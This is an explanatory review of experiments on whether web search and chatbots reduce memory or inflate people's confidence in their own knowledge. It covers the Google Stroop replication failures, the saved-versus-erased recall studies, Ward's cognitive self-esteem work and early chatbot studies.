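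*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, used browsing records from the analytics company Comscore to follow 4,394 people who began using chatbots regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. Their searches rose around the time they took up chatbots and then gradually declined, though the later estimates are too noisy to show whether search fell below its earlier level. The number of different websites they visited also rose and stayed higher for several weeks. People may take up a chatbot when they have a complicated project, which would increase their searching and browsing anyway.

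In more detailed records from 308 Chrome users, collected from May 2025, only about 8% of chatbot users' browsing sessions included a chatbot, and most of those also included a search engine. People visited about 21 different sites on average in sessions with both, compared with 17 in sessions with search alone and about 6 in sessions with a chatbot alone. When people switched tools and did not go back, they went from search to a chatbot 60% of the time.

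Using both a chatbot and search in one session does not mean that people were checking the chatbot's answers. The researchers counted a session as lasting until the person had been inactive for 30 minutes, and the median session with search alone lasted nearly two hours. Someone could therefore ask a chatbot to draft an email, later search for train times, and be counted as using both. Even so, the records make it unlikely that chatbots had simply replaced search for these people.

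The conversations also differed from the questions in most of the experiments. About two-thirds of the chatbot requests were for information, and of those, only about 4% asked for a particular fact, while roughly 60% asked for an explanation or help with a concept. People decide whether to ask partly by estimating how accurate their own answer would be. Those estimates are probably less reliable for these requests than for simple facts, because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain things.

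## Do people remember less when they expect to look something up again?

Someone who has just looked up why bread goes stale knows she can look it up again tomorrow. If she therefore makes less effort to remember the answer, searching affects how much she knows. Sparrow and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments in 2011. Later researchers have failed to reproduce the experiment on whether hard questions make people think of the internet. The other three tested memory and have a different replication record.

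### Does a hard question bring Google to mind?

Sparrow and colleagues used a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word and try to ignore its meaning. A word about something already on their mind is harder to ignore, so they take longer to name its colour.

Harvard undergraduates answered two sets of 16 yes-or-no trivia questions, one easy and one hard. The hard set included questions such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each set, the students held a six-digit number in memory while pressing a key to show whether each word on a screen was red or blue. Some words were related to computers, such as "browser" and "modem", and others were not, such as "hammer" and "piano".

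| Average response time | After easy questions | After hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| All computer words | 603 ms | 712 ms |
| All general words | 559 ms | 591 ms |
| "Google" and "Yahoo" | 638 ms | 818 ms |
| "Target" and "Nike" | 584 ms | 614 ms |

Hard questions slowed responses to the two search engines by 180 milliseconds and to the two consumer brands by 30. The researchers concluded that people who don't know an answer are primed to turn to a computer for it.

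Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. They took the first experiment in each paper that had a significant result, so they repeated the colour-naming experiment and not the memory experiments. They compared computer words with general words after hard questions, first with 104 people and then, when no clear difference appeared, with a total of 234. The original effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37. It was 0.11 in the first group and 0.05 in the full sample, small enough to be due to chance. The full sample had about an 81% chance of detecting a true effect half the original size.

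Sparrow objected to the replication's design. Camerer and colleagues had written their own software from the published description because they had asked for the original materials and received no reply, and Wegner had died in 2013. After they had their result, Sparrow explained that the original students had received a new six-digit number with every word, whereas the replication gave people one number to hold for a whole block. She also argued strongly against showing each word twice in a block, as the replication had done. She had run the original in 2006 and thought its computer words were out of date. Camerer and colleagues still found no effect when they checked only the first 24 trials of each block. They considered it implausible that the memory load explained the failure, but could not rule it out.

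Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, redesigned the experiment to address these objections and ran it in Berlin. The new German word list included "Spotify", "smartphone" and "Wikipedia", and 31 other people had confirmed that its computer words made them think of the internet. Participants saw each word only once and memorised a new number before every word. The main analysis covered the 89 of 117 participants aged 44 or younger, because the original study had tested undergraduates.

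After hard questions, people took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to general words. After easy questions, they took 901 and 830, so any slowing from internet words came after easy questions, although it was expected after hard ones. Hesselmann calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about five times more likely if hard questions had no special effect on internet words than if they had one, and about nine times more likely when all 117 people were included. Restricting the analysis to the 57 people who said they would normally look up a hard question online made almost no difference.

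The hard questions in the Berlin experiment may have been too easy. Participants got 60% of them right, compared with 47% in the original, where guessing would give 50%, so they may have felt less stumped and had less reason to think of a search engine. Showing each word only once also makes the response times noisy. Still, Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, also failed to replicate the effect.

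Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper. It reports 46 participants, Sparrow later said there were 69, and the published statistics do not exactly fit either number. The main comparison uses four words, which each student saw only once after each set of questions, and the researchers did not explain why they chose those four. They reported that the pattern held for the remaining words, but Hesselmann found this hard to reconcile with the published averages. The effect may not exist, and if it does, it is probably much smaller than the 2011 figures suggest.

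These failed replications do not bear on the memory experiments, because a person might make little effort to remember a fact she expects to find again even if she never thinks of Google when a question stumps her. The two effects are easy to confuse because their names are similar: McGill University's *digital amnesia has been exaggerated* uses "the Google effect" for forgetting something because we know we can look it up later, but what failed to replicate was the "Google Stroop effect". An online atlas of replications lists only one replication of Sparrow and colleagues' paper, the failed one by Camerer's team, so a reader could easily conclude that the whole paper had failed to replicate.

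### Saved or erased

In the simplest of the memory experiments, 60 people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half believed it would erase it. The researchers also told half of each group to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could from memory.

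| Share of statements recalled | Told to remember | Not told to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the computer to erase them | 29% | 31% |
| Expected the computer to save them | 19% | 22% |

People who expected the statements to disappear remembered about 12 of the 40, and those who expected them to stay remembered about 8. Telling people to remember the statements made no significant difference. Sparrow and colleagues compared the lower recall with earlier experiments in which people recalled less of what they did not expect to be tested on.

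The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because the published statistics are inconsistent. If the four groups were the same size, the averages and spreads in the paper would give a test statistic of about 10, which would be strong evidence. The paper reports 2.80, which only just passes the usual threshold for significance.

Another experiment tested people's memory for facts and for where those facts were saved. After a practice round that led them to expect later access to saved files, 28 people typed in 30 statements. After each one, the computer reported that it had saved the statement, saved it to a folder with a name such as "FACTS" or "ITEMS", or erased it. Participants then saw all 30 statements again, half of them with a name or date changed, and answered three questions about each.

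| Share of correct answers | Erased | Saved, no folder named | Saved to a named folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this exactly what you read? | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| Did the computer save it or erase it? | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| Which folder, if any? | 54% | 30% | 23% |

People again remembered the erased statements best, though by a smaller margin, perhaps because recognising a sentence is easier than recalling it. Sparrow and colleagues also concluded that people are better at remembering that they can access something than that they can't. The second row is weak evidence for this. The computer had saved two-thirds of the statements, so anyone who tended to guess "saved" when unsure would do better on those statements without remembering any more about them. The bottom row shows that people seldom knew which folder a statement was in.

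### Knowing where instead of knowing what

The last experiment produced the paper's best-known claim, that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. Thirty-two people typed in statements, and the computer saved each one to a folder with a generic name. They had ten minutes to write down the statements they could remember. The researchers then asked about the folders, for example, "What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?" People recalled 49% of the folders and 23% of the statements.

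Sparrow and colleagues pointed out that this comparison was uneven. The folder question named the subject, while people had to recall the statements without a hint, and there were far fewer folder names than statements to remember. So they looked at the statements one by one.

| | Recalled the folder | Did not recall the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the statement | 17% | 11% |
| Did not recall the statement | 30% | 38% |

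They took the 30% as a sign that people remember where a fact is when they have forgotten the fact. But in the table, people recalled the folder more often for statements they remembered (about 61%, or 17 out of 28) than for those they had forgotten (about 44%, or 30 out of 68). These figures are rough because they come from averages across people. The 30% is large mainly because people forgot most of the statements.

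Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, corrected the uneven comparison by giving hints for recalling both the statements and the folders. Twenty-two middle-school pupils in California read 30 statements and learned which folder, if any, held each one. They recalled 31% of the statements and 35% of the folders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The order of the questions mattered more. When pupils had to recall the statement first, they remembered only the statement in 29% of cases and only the folder in 16%. When they had to recall the folder first, they remembered only the statement in 11% of cases and only the folder in 33%. Trying to recall one may make it harder to recall the other. Sparrow's participants always tried to recall the statements first, so order does not explain why they remembered the folders better, but the hint probably explains much of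 the difference.

The idea of the internet as a memory partner suggests that people would store a fact's location in exchange for its content. These experiments do not show that trade-off, though in everyday life people may remember that a fact is on Wikipedia without remembering the fact.

### Has anyone repeated the recall result?

Nagam also repeated the comparison between saved and erased statements, with 20 pupils. They read 30 statements on an online form, half marked to be saved and half to be erased. Pupils told to remember the statements recalled 24% of the erased ones and 15% of the saved ones, while the other pupils recalled 26% and 13%. The gap is about the same as in 2011, and the instruction to remember again made little difference.

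This is weak support because each group had only ten pupils and Nagam used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.10 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each pupil also saw both kinds of statement, so some may have concentrated on those marked for erasure.

Schooler and Storm ran a better test, which examined when the effect appears. Before the experiment, people practised with a computer that saved information reliably for some of them and unreliably for others. People remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if saving had worked during practice.

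This result helps explain why the effect might appear in one laboratory and not another, since participants may doubt that the computer will keep their work. It also fits the view that people decide how much to remember partly by estimating how well a tool will store the information. Someone who has lost a file before, for example, has a reason to remember what is in the next one. But this condition also makes the finding easier to defend when a replication fails, because researchers can always say that the participants did not trust the computer. Independent teams would need to define the condition in advance and test many more people than Nagam did.

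### What saving makes room for

In the experiments so far, saving looks like a loss because researchers tested people on what they had saved without letting them look at it. Storm and Sean Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, tested whether saving one file affects how well people remember the next. Participants studied a list of words in one computer file, either saved the file or closed it without saving, and then studied a second file. They remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first.

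Storm and Stone attributed this to interference. People who must keep the first list in mind have less attention for the second, and can mix up words from the two lists. Saving the first list lets them set it aside. Two results support this explanation: the benefit disappeared when people thought saving was unreliable, and when the first file contained too little to interfere with the second.

Forgetting saved information can be a reasonable way to use limited memory. A student who saves her notes on starch before reading about yeast may learn more about yeast. Whether this helps her overall depends on having the notes when she needs them. She will have them in her own kitchen, but not in an exam or in a conversation where she has to notice that someone else is wrong about starch.

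### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), *Google effects on memory*, has the same main title as the 2011 paper. It combines 35 comparisons from 22 articles, covering 30,889 people aged 12 to 89, to estimate an overall effect. Gong and Yang describe this effect as moderate and statistically significant but don't give a figure for it in the text. Individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. An effect of 4.38 would mean that two groups hardly overlapped, which almost never happens in memory research.

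Not all of the 30,889 people took part in tests of whether expecting to look something up weakens memory. The comparisons fall into five categories, none of which is simply recall.

| Category | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Cognitive measurement | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Behavioural phenotype (patterns of behaviour) | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
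| Cognitive self-esteem | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Psychophysiology, such as brain imaging | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

Cognitive self-esteem is a questionnaire score for confidence in one's own thinking, memory and ability to find information, so it does not measure memory itself. Gong and Yang's cognitive load category includes the 2011 paper, work on whether having a smartphone nearby affects short-term memory, and work on smartphone-based memory training for older people. Their behavioural phenotype category includes a comparison of reading on screen with reading on paper. Averaging such different studies does not estimate the effect of expecting to look something up, even if every study is sound.

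Their conclusions also go beyond their analysis. They state in the abstract that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers, stronger in people who have used the internet before, and weaker in people who know more. But they list only publication year, region, sex, age, sample size and type of study as factors they tested, and testing these would not show any of those differences.

Region was the only factor that mattered, and Gong and Yang seem to have read that result backwards. They conclude from a coefficient of −1.04 that North Americans are more susceptible, but a negative coefficient means a smaller effect than in the comparison region, which appears to be Asia. They also left out unpublished studies and judged publication bias only by whether a plot looked symmetrical, which is hard to tell when effects range from −0.85 to 4.38.

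Gong and Yang conclude that frequent searching may change how people think and remember. Experiments that assign people to conditions can support a causal claim like this, but comparisons between heavy and light internet users cannot do so alone, because the two groups differ in other ways. Even a tidier meta-analysis of those comparisons would have this problem.

The British survey by Kang and Malvaso has the same weakness. It linked internet use to better memory but can't show that one caused the other. Although the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and education, that could not remove every difference between internet users and non-users, such as the skill and confidence needed to go online in 2011.

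### What survives

The best-supported finding is that people tend to recall less of something when they believe a computer has reliably saved it and then have to do without the computer. In the two experiments that measured recall, the difference was about a tenth of the statements. The effect appeared in the 2011 experiments, in Schooler and Storm's work and, more weakly, in Nagam's. Two of those three had few participants, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. All the tests came soon after the reading, so we don't know whether the gap would remain a month later, when people would have forgotten most of the erased statements too.

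It is also uncertain how much this has to do with the internet. The British Psychological Society noted when the 2011 paper appeared that its experiments had not involved the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had a similar effect. Finding a fact online again is less certain than reopening a saved file, because the page may have moved or changed.

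Experiments in which people actually search the web are closer to daily life, but they change more than one thing at once. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, in which people who searched for and found information learned less than people who read the same information on a screen. The researchers' explanation was that people store less when they see that Google can reliably supply the information. That would match the saving experiments, but the searchers also had to word queries and choose among links, which may have distracted them from the reading.

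A chatbot user can ask again at any time but may not get the same answer. If people store less because a source is reliable, then users who have never noticed contradictions in a chatbot's answers should remember less of those answers than users who have. None of the saving experiments tested this. Their participants expected the computer to return exactly the words they had typed.

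## Does searching the web make people overrate what they know?

The saving experiments measured how much people remembered, which is separate from how much they believe they know. People often misjudge their own knowledge, even when no computer is involved.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood ordinary devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet. People rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, notes that it is especially common for knowledge of causes, and that explaining something can dispel it.

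Most people think they know how the parts of a bicycle fit together. *Limits of functional illiteracy in explaining human misinformation* describes work by Lawson in which people, including expert cyclists, failed to pick out the correct picture of a bicycle from others with the parts in the wrong places.

People easily overrate their own explanations because there is no clear point at which an explanation is complete. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia notices the gap, but someone who knows that the heart pumps blood may not notice that she can't explain what its valves do. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, point out that the same account of the circulation may be good enough for a first-grader and far too thin for a medical student, so people may judge their own explanations by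 an easier standard than a researcher does.

People may also feel they understand something because they know that someone else does. *Too humble for words* reviews experiments in which people rated their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon more highly after hearing that experts understood it. In others, people who had internet access gave higher estimates of how well they could answer factual questions without it. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Ferguson, McLean and Risko, in which people with web access were slightly more likely to say they didn't know an answer. But their participants had to produce any answer they claimed to know, whereas people can rate their general ability without having to back it up.

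### Looking up one thing and feeling sure about another

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments, reported in *Searching for Explanations*, to test whether searching the web strengthens people's illusion that they know more than they do. In the basic design, people considered a few questions about how things work, such as a zip. One group looked up the explanations online and the other relied on what they already knew. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on other topics that nobody had looked up, such as why cloudy nights are warmer.

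The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings on an unrelated topic. Reading about zips doesn't teach anyone about clouds, so the higher ratings suggest that searching had changed their view of themselves.

The searchers had also read good explanations, though, and the other group had not. To give both groups the same explanations, the researchers told searchers which page to find, such as one on the *Scientific American* site, and showed the other group the text from that page, the British Psychological Society reported. Searchers still rated their own knowledge higher, even when both groups had spent the same amount of time. Giving people a link to the page, instead of having them search for it, did not raise their ratings.

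PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015) reported that people rated their knowledge more highly after searching the web, even when they hadn't found what they were looking for. This can't be explained by people reading a clear answer and taking credit for it. Fisher and his colleagues thought people were confusing access to information with understanding it, and people can feel they have that access even when a particular search is going badly.

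Mattes and Pieschl point out that these experiments did not test whether people could answer the questions. The results therefore show that searchers and non-searchers judged themselves differently, but not which group judged more accurately.

### Ward's trivia experiments

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people that tested the account Ward had developed in his dissertation, using trivia instead of explanations. In the first experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions, either alone or with Google, and then filled in a questionnaire on cognitive self-esteem. Its items included "I have a better memory than most people" and "I am smart" (Reynolds, 2021, *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*).

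Google users got more answers right and felt better able to find information, which is reasonable because they had just done so. They also rated their memories more highly, although they had learned nothing about their memories from the quiz.

A questionnaire can't show whether the higher rating was wrong, so Ward also asked people to predict their scores on a second quiz that they would take without Google. Those who had used Google on the first quiz predicted higher scores. In the third experiment, he gave everyone the correct answers to the first quiz, collected their predictions and then ran the second quiz. The Google users scored no higher on it than the people who had worked alone.

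Doing well might make people feel clever, whatever the reason for it. In the fourth experiment, Ward tested this by falsely telling some of the people who had worked alone that they had got 8 out of 10 right. According to Sanchez (2022), in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, those who believed this score were about as confident in their memories as the Google users. Those who doubted it were about as confident as people who had worked alone and received no score. So Google users seem to treat their results much as people treat a good score of their own. However, Ward could assign the false score at random but not the belief in it, which weakens the comparison. People who already think well of their memories are more likely to believe the score.

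Ward expected searching to have its largest effect on questions that people half know, because before they search, people already know the answer to an easy question and know that they don't know the answer to a very hard one. When he varied the difficulty, using Google raised all the self-ratings after questions of medium difficulty and none of them after easy ones. After hard questions, it did not change how people rated their minds, but it raised the scores they predicted on similar questions. Ward's explanation does not predict that last result, because people who had no idea of an answer should have found it hard to believe that they had known it all along.

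### Does speed explain it?

Ward's explanation depends on fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. People normally use that ease to judge what they know. A friend's name recalled at once feels better known than one that takes a minute, and an answer that Google supplies just as quickly may feel like a memory too.

Ward tested this by slowing Google down. According to McCombs School of Business' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, people who waited 25 seconds for their results were no more confident in their memories than people who had worked alone, and they did not predict higher scores on a later quiz. In another experiment, people he asked to write down their own answers before searching rated their memories lower, and expected to know less in future, than people who had simply searched.

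Neither result shows that speed itself was responsible. Twenty-five seconds is long enough to try to remember the answer and fail, so the wait may have worked by giving people evidence of how much they remember. Writing down answers gives even better evidence. Someone who writes ten answers and then finds that Google contradicts six of them learns that she knew only four. She would have good reason to lower her opinion of her memory even if she had never confused it with Google.

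Flanagin and Lew (2022), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, tried to separate these possibilities. In their first study, 178 people answered 15 trivia questions of medium difficulty. One group searched immediately, as fast as they could. Another had to think about each question for six seconds before searching. The third wrote down answers to all 15 questions before searching.

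| | Searched at once | Thought, then searched | Answered, then searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score on a similar quiz without the web | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Confidence in own thinking (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| Confidence in own memory (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Perceived difficulty of the questions (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.52 | 3.10 |

Writing down answers lowered the expected score by about 11 points, which agrees with Ward. Ratings of memory differed in the same direction, but the differences across the three groups could easily have been due to chance. Thinking for six seconds didn't change the expected score, though it should have lowered it a little if confidence rises with fluency. Flanagin and Lew suggest that six seconds may have been too short for people to realise that they didn't know an answer. If so, a short delay is useful only if it leads people to discover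 the limits of their memory.

Flanagin and Lew also describe two findings that support the fluency explanation. Stone and Storm found that the faster people located trivia answers online, the better they expected to do on a later test of those answers. Hamilton and Yao found that people who searched on their own phones or laptops rated their minds more highly than people who used the laboratory's devices, presumably because their own were easier to use. Stone and Storm's result is a correlation, and answers on familiar subjects may be both quicker to find and easier to remember. Their participants were also predicting how well they would remember something they had just read, not judging their memories in general. *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* (Hamilton and Qi, 2023) extends the argument to features such as Google's knowledge panels, which put an answer on the results page.

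### Does the searching itself matter?

Fisher and his colleagues found that people who received an answer without searching rated themselves lower than people who had to look for it, which suggests that ease is not the whole explanation. Flanagin and Lew, in their second study, had 266 people answer the 15 questions unaided, then told some to look up the answers, showed others the answers, and gave the rest nothing.

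| | Searched for the answers | Received the answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own thinking (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Confidence in own memory (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.38 | 3.36 |
| Confidence in finding information (1 to 5) | 4.28 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Expected score on a similar quiz without the web | 67% | 65% | 64% |

People who searched rated their memories higher than did people who were given the answers or people who never saw them, even though the searchers had already written down their own answers and could see which ones were wrong. Searching did not raise people's confidence in their thinking above that of people who never saw the answers, but it prevented the drop that occurred when people were given the answers. The scores people expected on the next quiz hardly differed between the groups, so searching can make people think better of their memory without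 making them expect to do much better.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) provides the best support from another laboratory for Fisher's finding. Across four experiments, people who had searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things more highly than people who had read the same explanations without searching. Eliseev's dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, extends the work to looking up translations and solving word searches, and concludes that the effect of searching depends on the cues available while people search.

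One comparison in Ward's work fits both explanations. In his last experiment, people answered 50 questions, some from memory and others with either Google or Wikipedia. They later saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and had to say which they had answered themselves and which with the internet. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to claim an online answer as their own. Ward argued that a Wikipedia page surrounds the answer with other material, which slows readers down and reminds them that the information came from elsewhere. But the Wikipedia group also received a direct link to the right page, so they did less searching. An advantage of this experiment over the others is that it directly tested whether people remembered where an answer came from, instead of inferring a mistake about the source from their high opinion of themselves.

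*Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on outside help more generally, in tasks that tested memory and other abilities. People judged themselves more accurately when help came after a delay, which fits Ward's result, and when they had to choose to receive it. The second result seems to contradict the finding that searching for an answer raises confidence more than receiving one. But in most of the search experiments, the researchers told participants to search instead of letting them decide. Deciding that they need help may make people notice a gap in their knowledge, while searching on instruction may only make them feel they have done something well.

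A chatbot does the searching and choosing for its user, so it may raise people's ratings of their own knowledge less than a search engine does if the act of searching is what raises them. If those ratings rise because answers are easy to get, a chatbot may raise them more.

### Knowing the answers after seeing them

In their third study, Flanagin and Lew tested whether people overrate their performance on a quiz they have already taken. First, 472 people answered the 15 questions unaided. Then, as in the second study, some searched for the answers, others were given them and the rest got nothing. Everyone then estimated how they had ranked against the other participants, from 0 for the bottom to 99 for the top. The table gives the average estimate minus the actual rank for each quarter of the participants.

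| Quarter, by actual score | Searched for the answers | Received the answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +28 | +28 | +33 |
| Second | +26 | +23 | +14 |
| Third | +8 | +7 | −3 |
| Highest | −5 | −4 | −15 |

Low scorers often overestimate their results and high scorers often underestimate theirs, partly because someone at the bottom can hardly guess too low. The differences between columns are more informative. Seeing the answers raised people's estimates by roughly 10 points in every quarter except the lowest, whether or not they had searched. The most likely reason is hindsight bias, in which people who see an answer feel they knew it all along. High scorers may also have realized from the answers that they had done well.

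The best performers judged themselves more accurately with the answers, placing themselves about 5 points too low instead of 15. A tool that raises everyone's opinion of themselves makes some people overconfident and others less underconfident, so an average rise in self-ratings doesn't show that people are judging themselves worse.

### Experiments that scored the answers

Stephanie Pieschl (2021) used explanatory questions from Fisher and his colleagues' work but had people write out answers, which raters scored, so she could compare people's confidence with their performance. People who used the web were more overconfident than people who did not, by 0.55 standard deviations in the main comparison.

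Mattes and Pieschl repeated the experiment with 166 people. Each person had 15 minutes to answer one question using the web and another without it. The questions included how tornadoes form and why Swiss cheese has holes. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after writing. Two raters scored the answers from 0 to 7 without knowing which ones had involved the web.

| Confidence minus score, in points | With the web | Without the web | Difference in standard deviations |
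|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| After answering | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The web again made people more overconfident, but only about a third as much as in the original study. Mattes and Pieschl call the differences significant, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.035, but these appear to come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had planned a different analysis, which gives the same result as a two-sided test when comparing two conditions. Some participants may also have ignored the instructions. In the half of the sample that recorded their screens, the researchers removed six people who had used the web when told not to or hadn't used it when told to. They couldn't check the other half, although the results for the two halves did not differ noticeably.

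Each person also answered two more questions after seeing the marking scheme the raters would use. Their confidence fell but their scores did not change, and when they used the web, their ratings came close to their actual performance. So part of the apparent overconfidence was disagreement about what counts as a good explanation. The questions with the marking scheme always came second, when people might have grown more cautious anyway, but the researchers report similar results from a comparison between separate groups.

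Dunn, Risko and colleagues (2021) scored people's answers to factual questions. Mattes and Pieschl report that people in this experiment, too, judged their performance less accurately with the internet than without it. Dunn's team also found lower metacognitive sensitivity with the internet, meaning that people's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers they should check. Differences in accuracy can distort that measure, however. Pieschl's participants were most overconfident before answering, but in Dunn's experiment the internet inflated confidence more when people looked back on their answers.

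Pieschl's participants rated answers that they wrote with the web's help, which is a different judgement from the one that Fisher and Ward studied. Someone may overrate an answer she put together from three websites and still know that she couldn't have written it alone. Pieschl's experiments therefore show that people can be overconfident while using the web, but they don't replicate the finding that searching inflates people's view of what they know without it.

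### A growth model with a confusing result

Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals’ Cognitive Self-Esteem*, followed 164 students in two information technology courses over four sessions. Students first tried to answer a general-knowledge question, such as what the highest mountain in South America is, without a search engine. In the next session they could search for the answer, and they then repeated both steps with another question. They filled in Ward's questionnaire each time. Akgun and Toker report that students' cognitive self-esteem rose whenever they could search, mainly among those who started with low scores.

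The study's statistics are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The model codes sessions without search as 1 and sessions with search as 0, so the reported positive slope of 0.27 would mean that self-esteem was higher without search. One sentence in the results describes scores falling when students gained access, but the next gives the opposite conclusion. The larger changes among low scorers may also be partly chance, because people who score unusually low once tend to score nearer the average the next time. And since each question came first without search and then with it, a student could feel better the second time because she had already seen the question. The study is weak evidence for or against the effect until someone resolves the contradiction.

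### How large is the effect?

The effect on self-ratings taken just after a search looks small to moderate. Flanagin and Lew report that the condition people were in explained about 3% and 4% of the variation in two experiments by Hamilton and Yao, and about 3% of the variation in self-rated memory in their own second study. In that study, searchers rated their memories about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who saw no answers. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 65% of searchers would rate their memories above the other group's average, compared with 50% if searching made no difference.

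The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size. Ward, Fisher and his colleagues, Hamilton and Yao, and Eliseev and Marsh all found higher self-ratings after searching, and Flanagin and Lew found them on some measures. Together, these experiments are better evidence than any one of them, but they share some weaknesses. Flanagin and Lew recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where researchers can't see whether someone follows instructions to avoid the web. The experiments also used search engines from the early 2010s to the early 2020s, before Google commonly placed an AI overview above the links. The effect in Pieschl's work dropped from 0.55 to less than 0.2, which is a reason to expect other early estimates to shrink when researchers repeat the experiments with more people.

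Part of the gap between searchers and non-searchers could also come from non-searchers rating themselves lower. People who answer trivia without help often get many questions wrong, which may lower their opinion of themselves. Hamilton and Yao tried to allow for this with a third group that received no instructions about Google, and the Google users rated themselves higher than that group too. But people in the third group were free to search, so their ratings don't show how people would rate themselves without taking a quiz or using a search engine.

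Self-ratings can show that searching changes how people see themselves, but not that it makes them less accurate, because there is no correct answer to whether someone is "smart". To measure accuracy, researchers need scores from a later test taken without the web. In Ward's third experiment, the Google users expected higher scores than the other group and then did no better, so their extra confidence was unwarranted. But the people who worked alone may have expected too little, so researchers still have to compare each group's predictions with its own scores.

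Ratings collected minutes after a search don't show whether the extra confidence lasts. Someone who feels knowledgeable for an hour after reading about starch may do no harm, unless she has to explain it during that hour or decides she doesn't need to study it. Reynolds notes that deciding not to study could affect learning, since people who assume they already know something may not treat it as worth remembering. Researchers could test this by letting people study after they search and checking whether the most confident ones stop too soon.

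## Does using a chatbot make people overrate themselves too?

People usually rate their own minds more highly after searching the web, but the results for chatbots seem mixed. In one experiment, using a search engine raised people's opinion of themselves, but using a conversational program did not. In another, students who had asked ChatGPT for an explanation overrated themselves more than students who had read the same text. Other people became less confident after using ChatGPT, while people who took a test with its help greatly overestimated how well they had done.

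These results can all be right, because the researchers asked people to judge different things and compared them with different groups. Someone can think less of her memory and still overestimate her test score.

### Judging one's own mind

Ward's theory led to two rival predictions. One was that people would mistake a chatbot's ready-made answers for their own knowledge more readily than they would search results. The other was that the chatbot's human manner would remind them that the knowledge came from outside. *Mind or Machine?* (Hamilton, Ward and Yao, 2025) found support for the second prediction.

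In Hamilton and her colleagues' first experiment, some people looked for information with a search engine and others with a digital agent, a program that answers questions in conversation. Cognitive self-esteem was higher after using the search engine but not after using the agent. The second experiment compared a humanised agent with a plainer one and with thinking alone. The humanised agent may have left people with lower cognitive self-esteem than either alternative. The researchers concluded that conversation appears to clarify the boundary between one's own knowledge and outside knowledge.

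The paper came out in 2025, but its agents are probably older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The same three researchers presented two studies on this question at conferences in 2019, according to the University of Illinois College of Media's *Doctoral student Hamilton researches relationships with technology*. Hamilton said there that some students had used a "program" on a digital assistant, while others had used a digital assistant named "Sasha". Those who used the "program" believed they were smarter. *Mind or Machine?* cites IBM's Watson Assistant, a product for building such agents, so the researchers may have used it.

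Digital assistants of that period mostly gave short replies taken from a web page or a script. If someone asked why bread goes stale, an assistant might give a sentence about starch, whereas ChatGPT would write several paragraphs that the person could repeat to a friend. The first prediction depends on answers like ChatGPT's, so these experiments test the effect of a human manner better than the effect of a modern chatbot.

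The first experiment doesn't establish that a human manner was the cause, because the agent also spared people the work of choosing among links. In other experiments, people who searched for an answer rated themselves higher than people who received it. The second experiment is a better test of the cause. If it is the one Hamilton described, its two assistants differed mainly in whether they had a name.

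Utz's *Communicative AI as Extended Mind* looked for the same pattern by surveying regular users of ChatGPT, Alexa and similar systems six times within a year. Utz expected people who saw the AI as a social actor to have lower cognitive self-esteem than those who saw it as a tool, especially if they talked to it aloud. She found no significant difference, and talking aloud did not change that. In some of the surveys, people who used both voice and text had the highest cognitive self-esteem.

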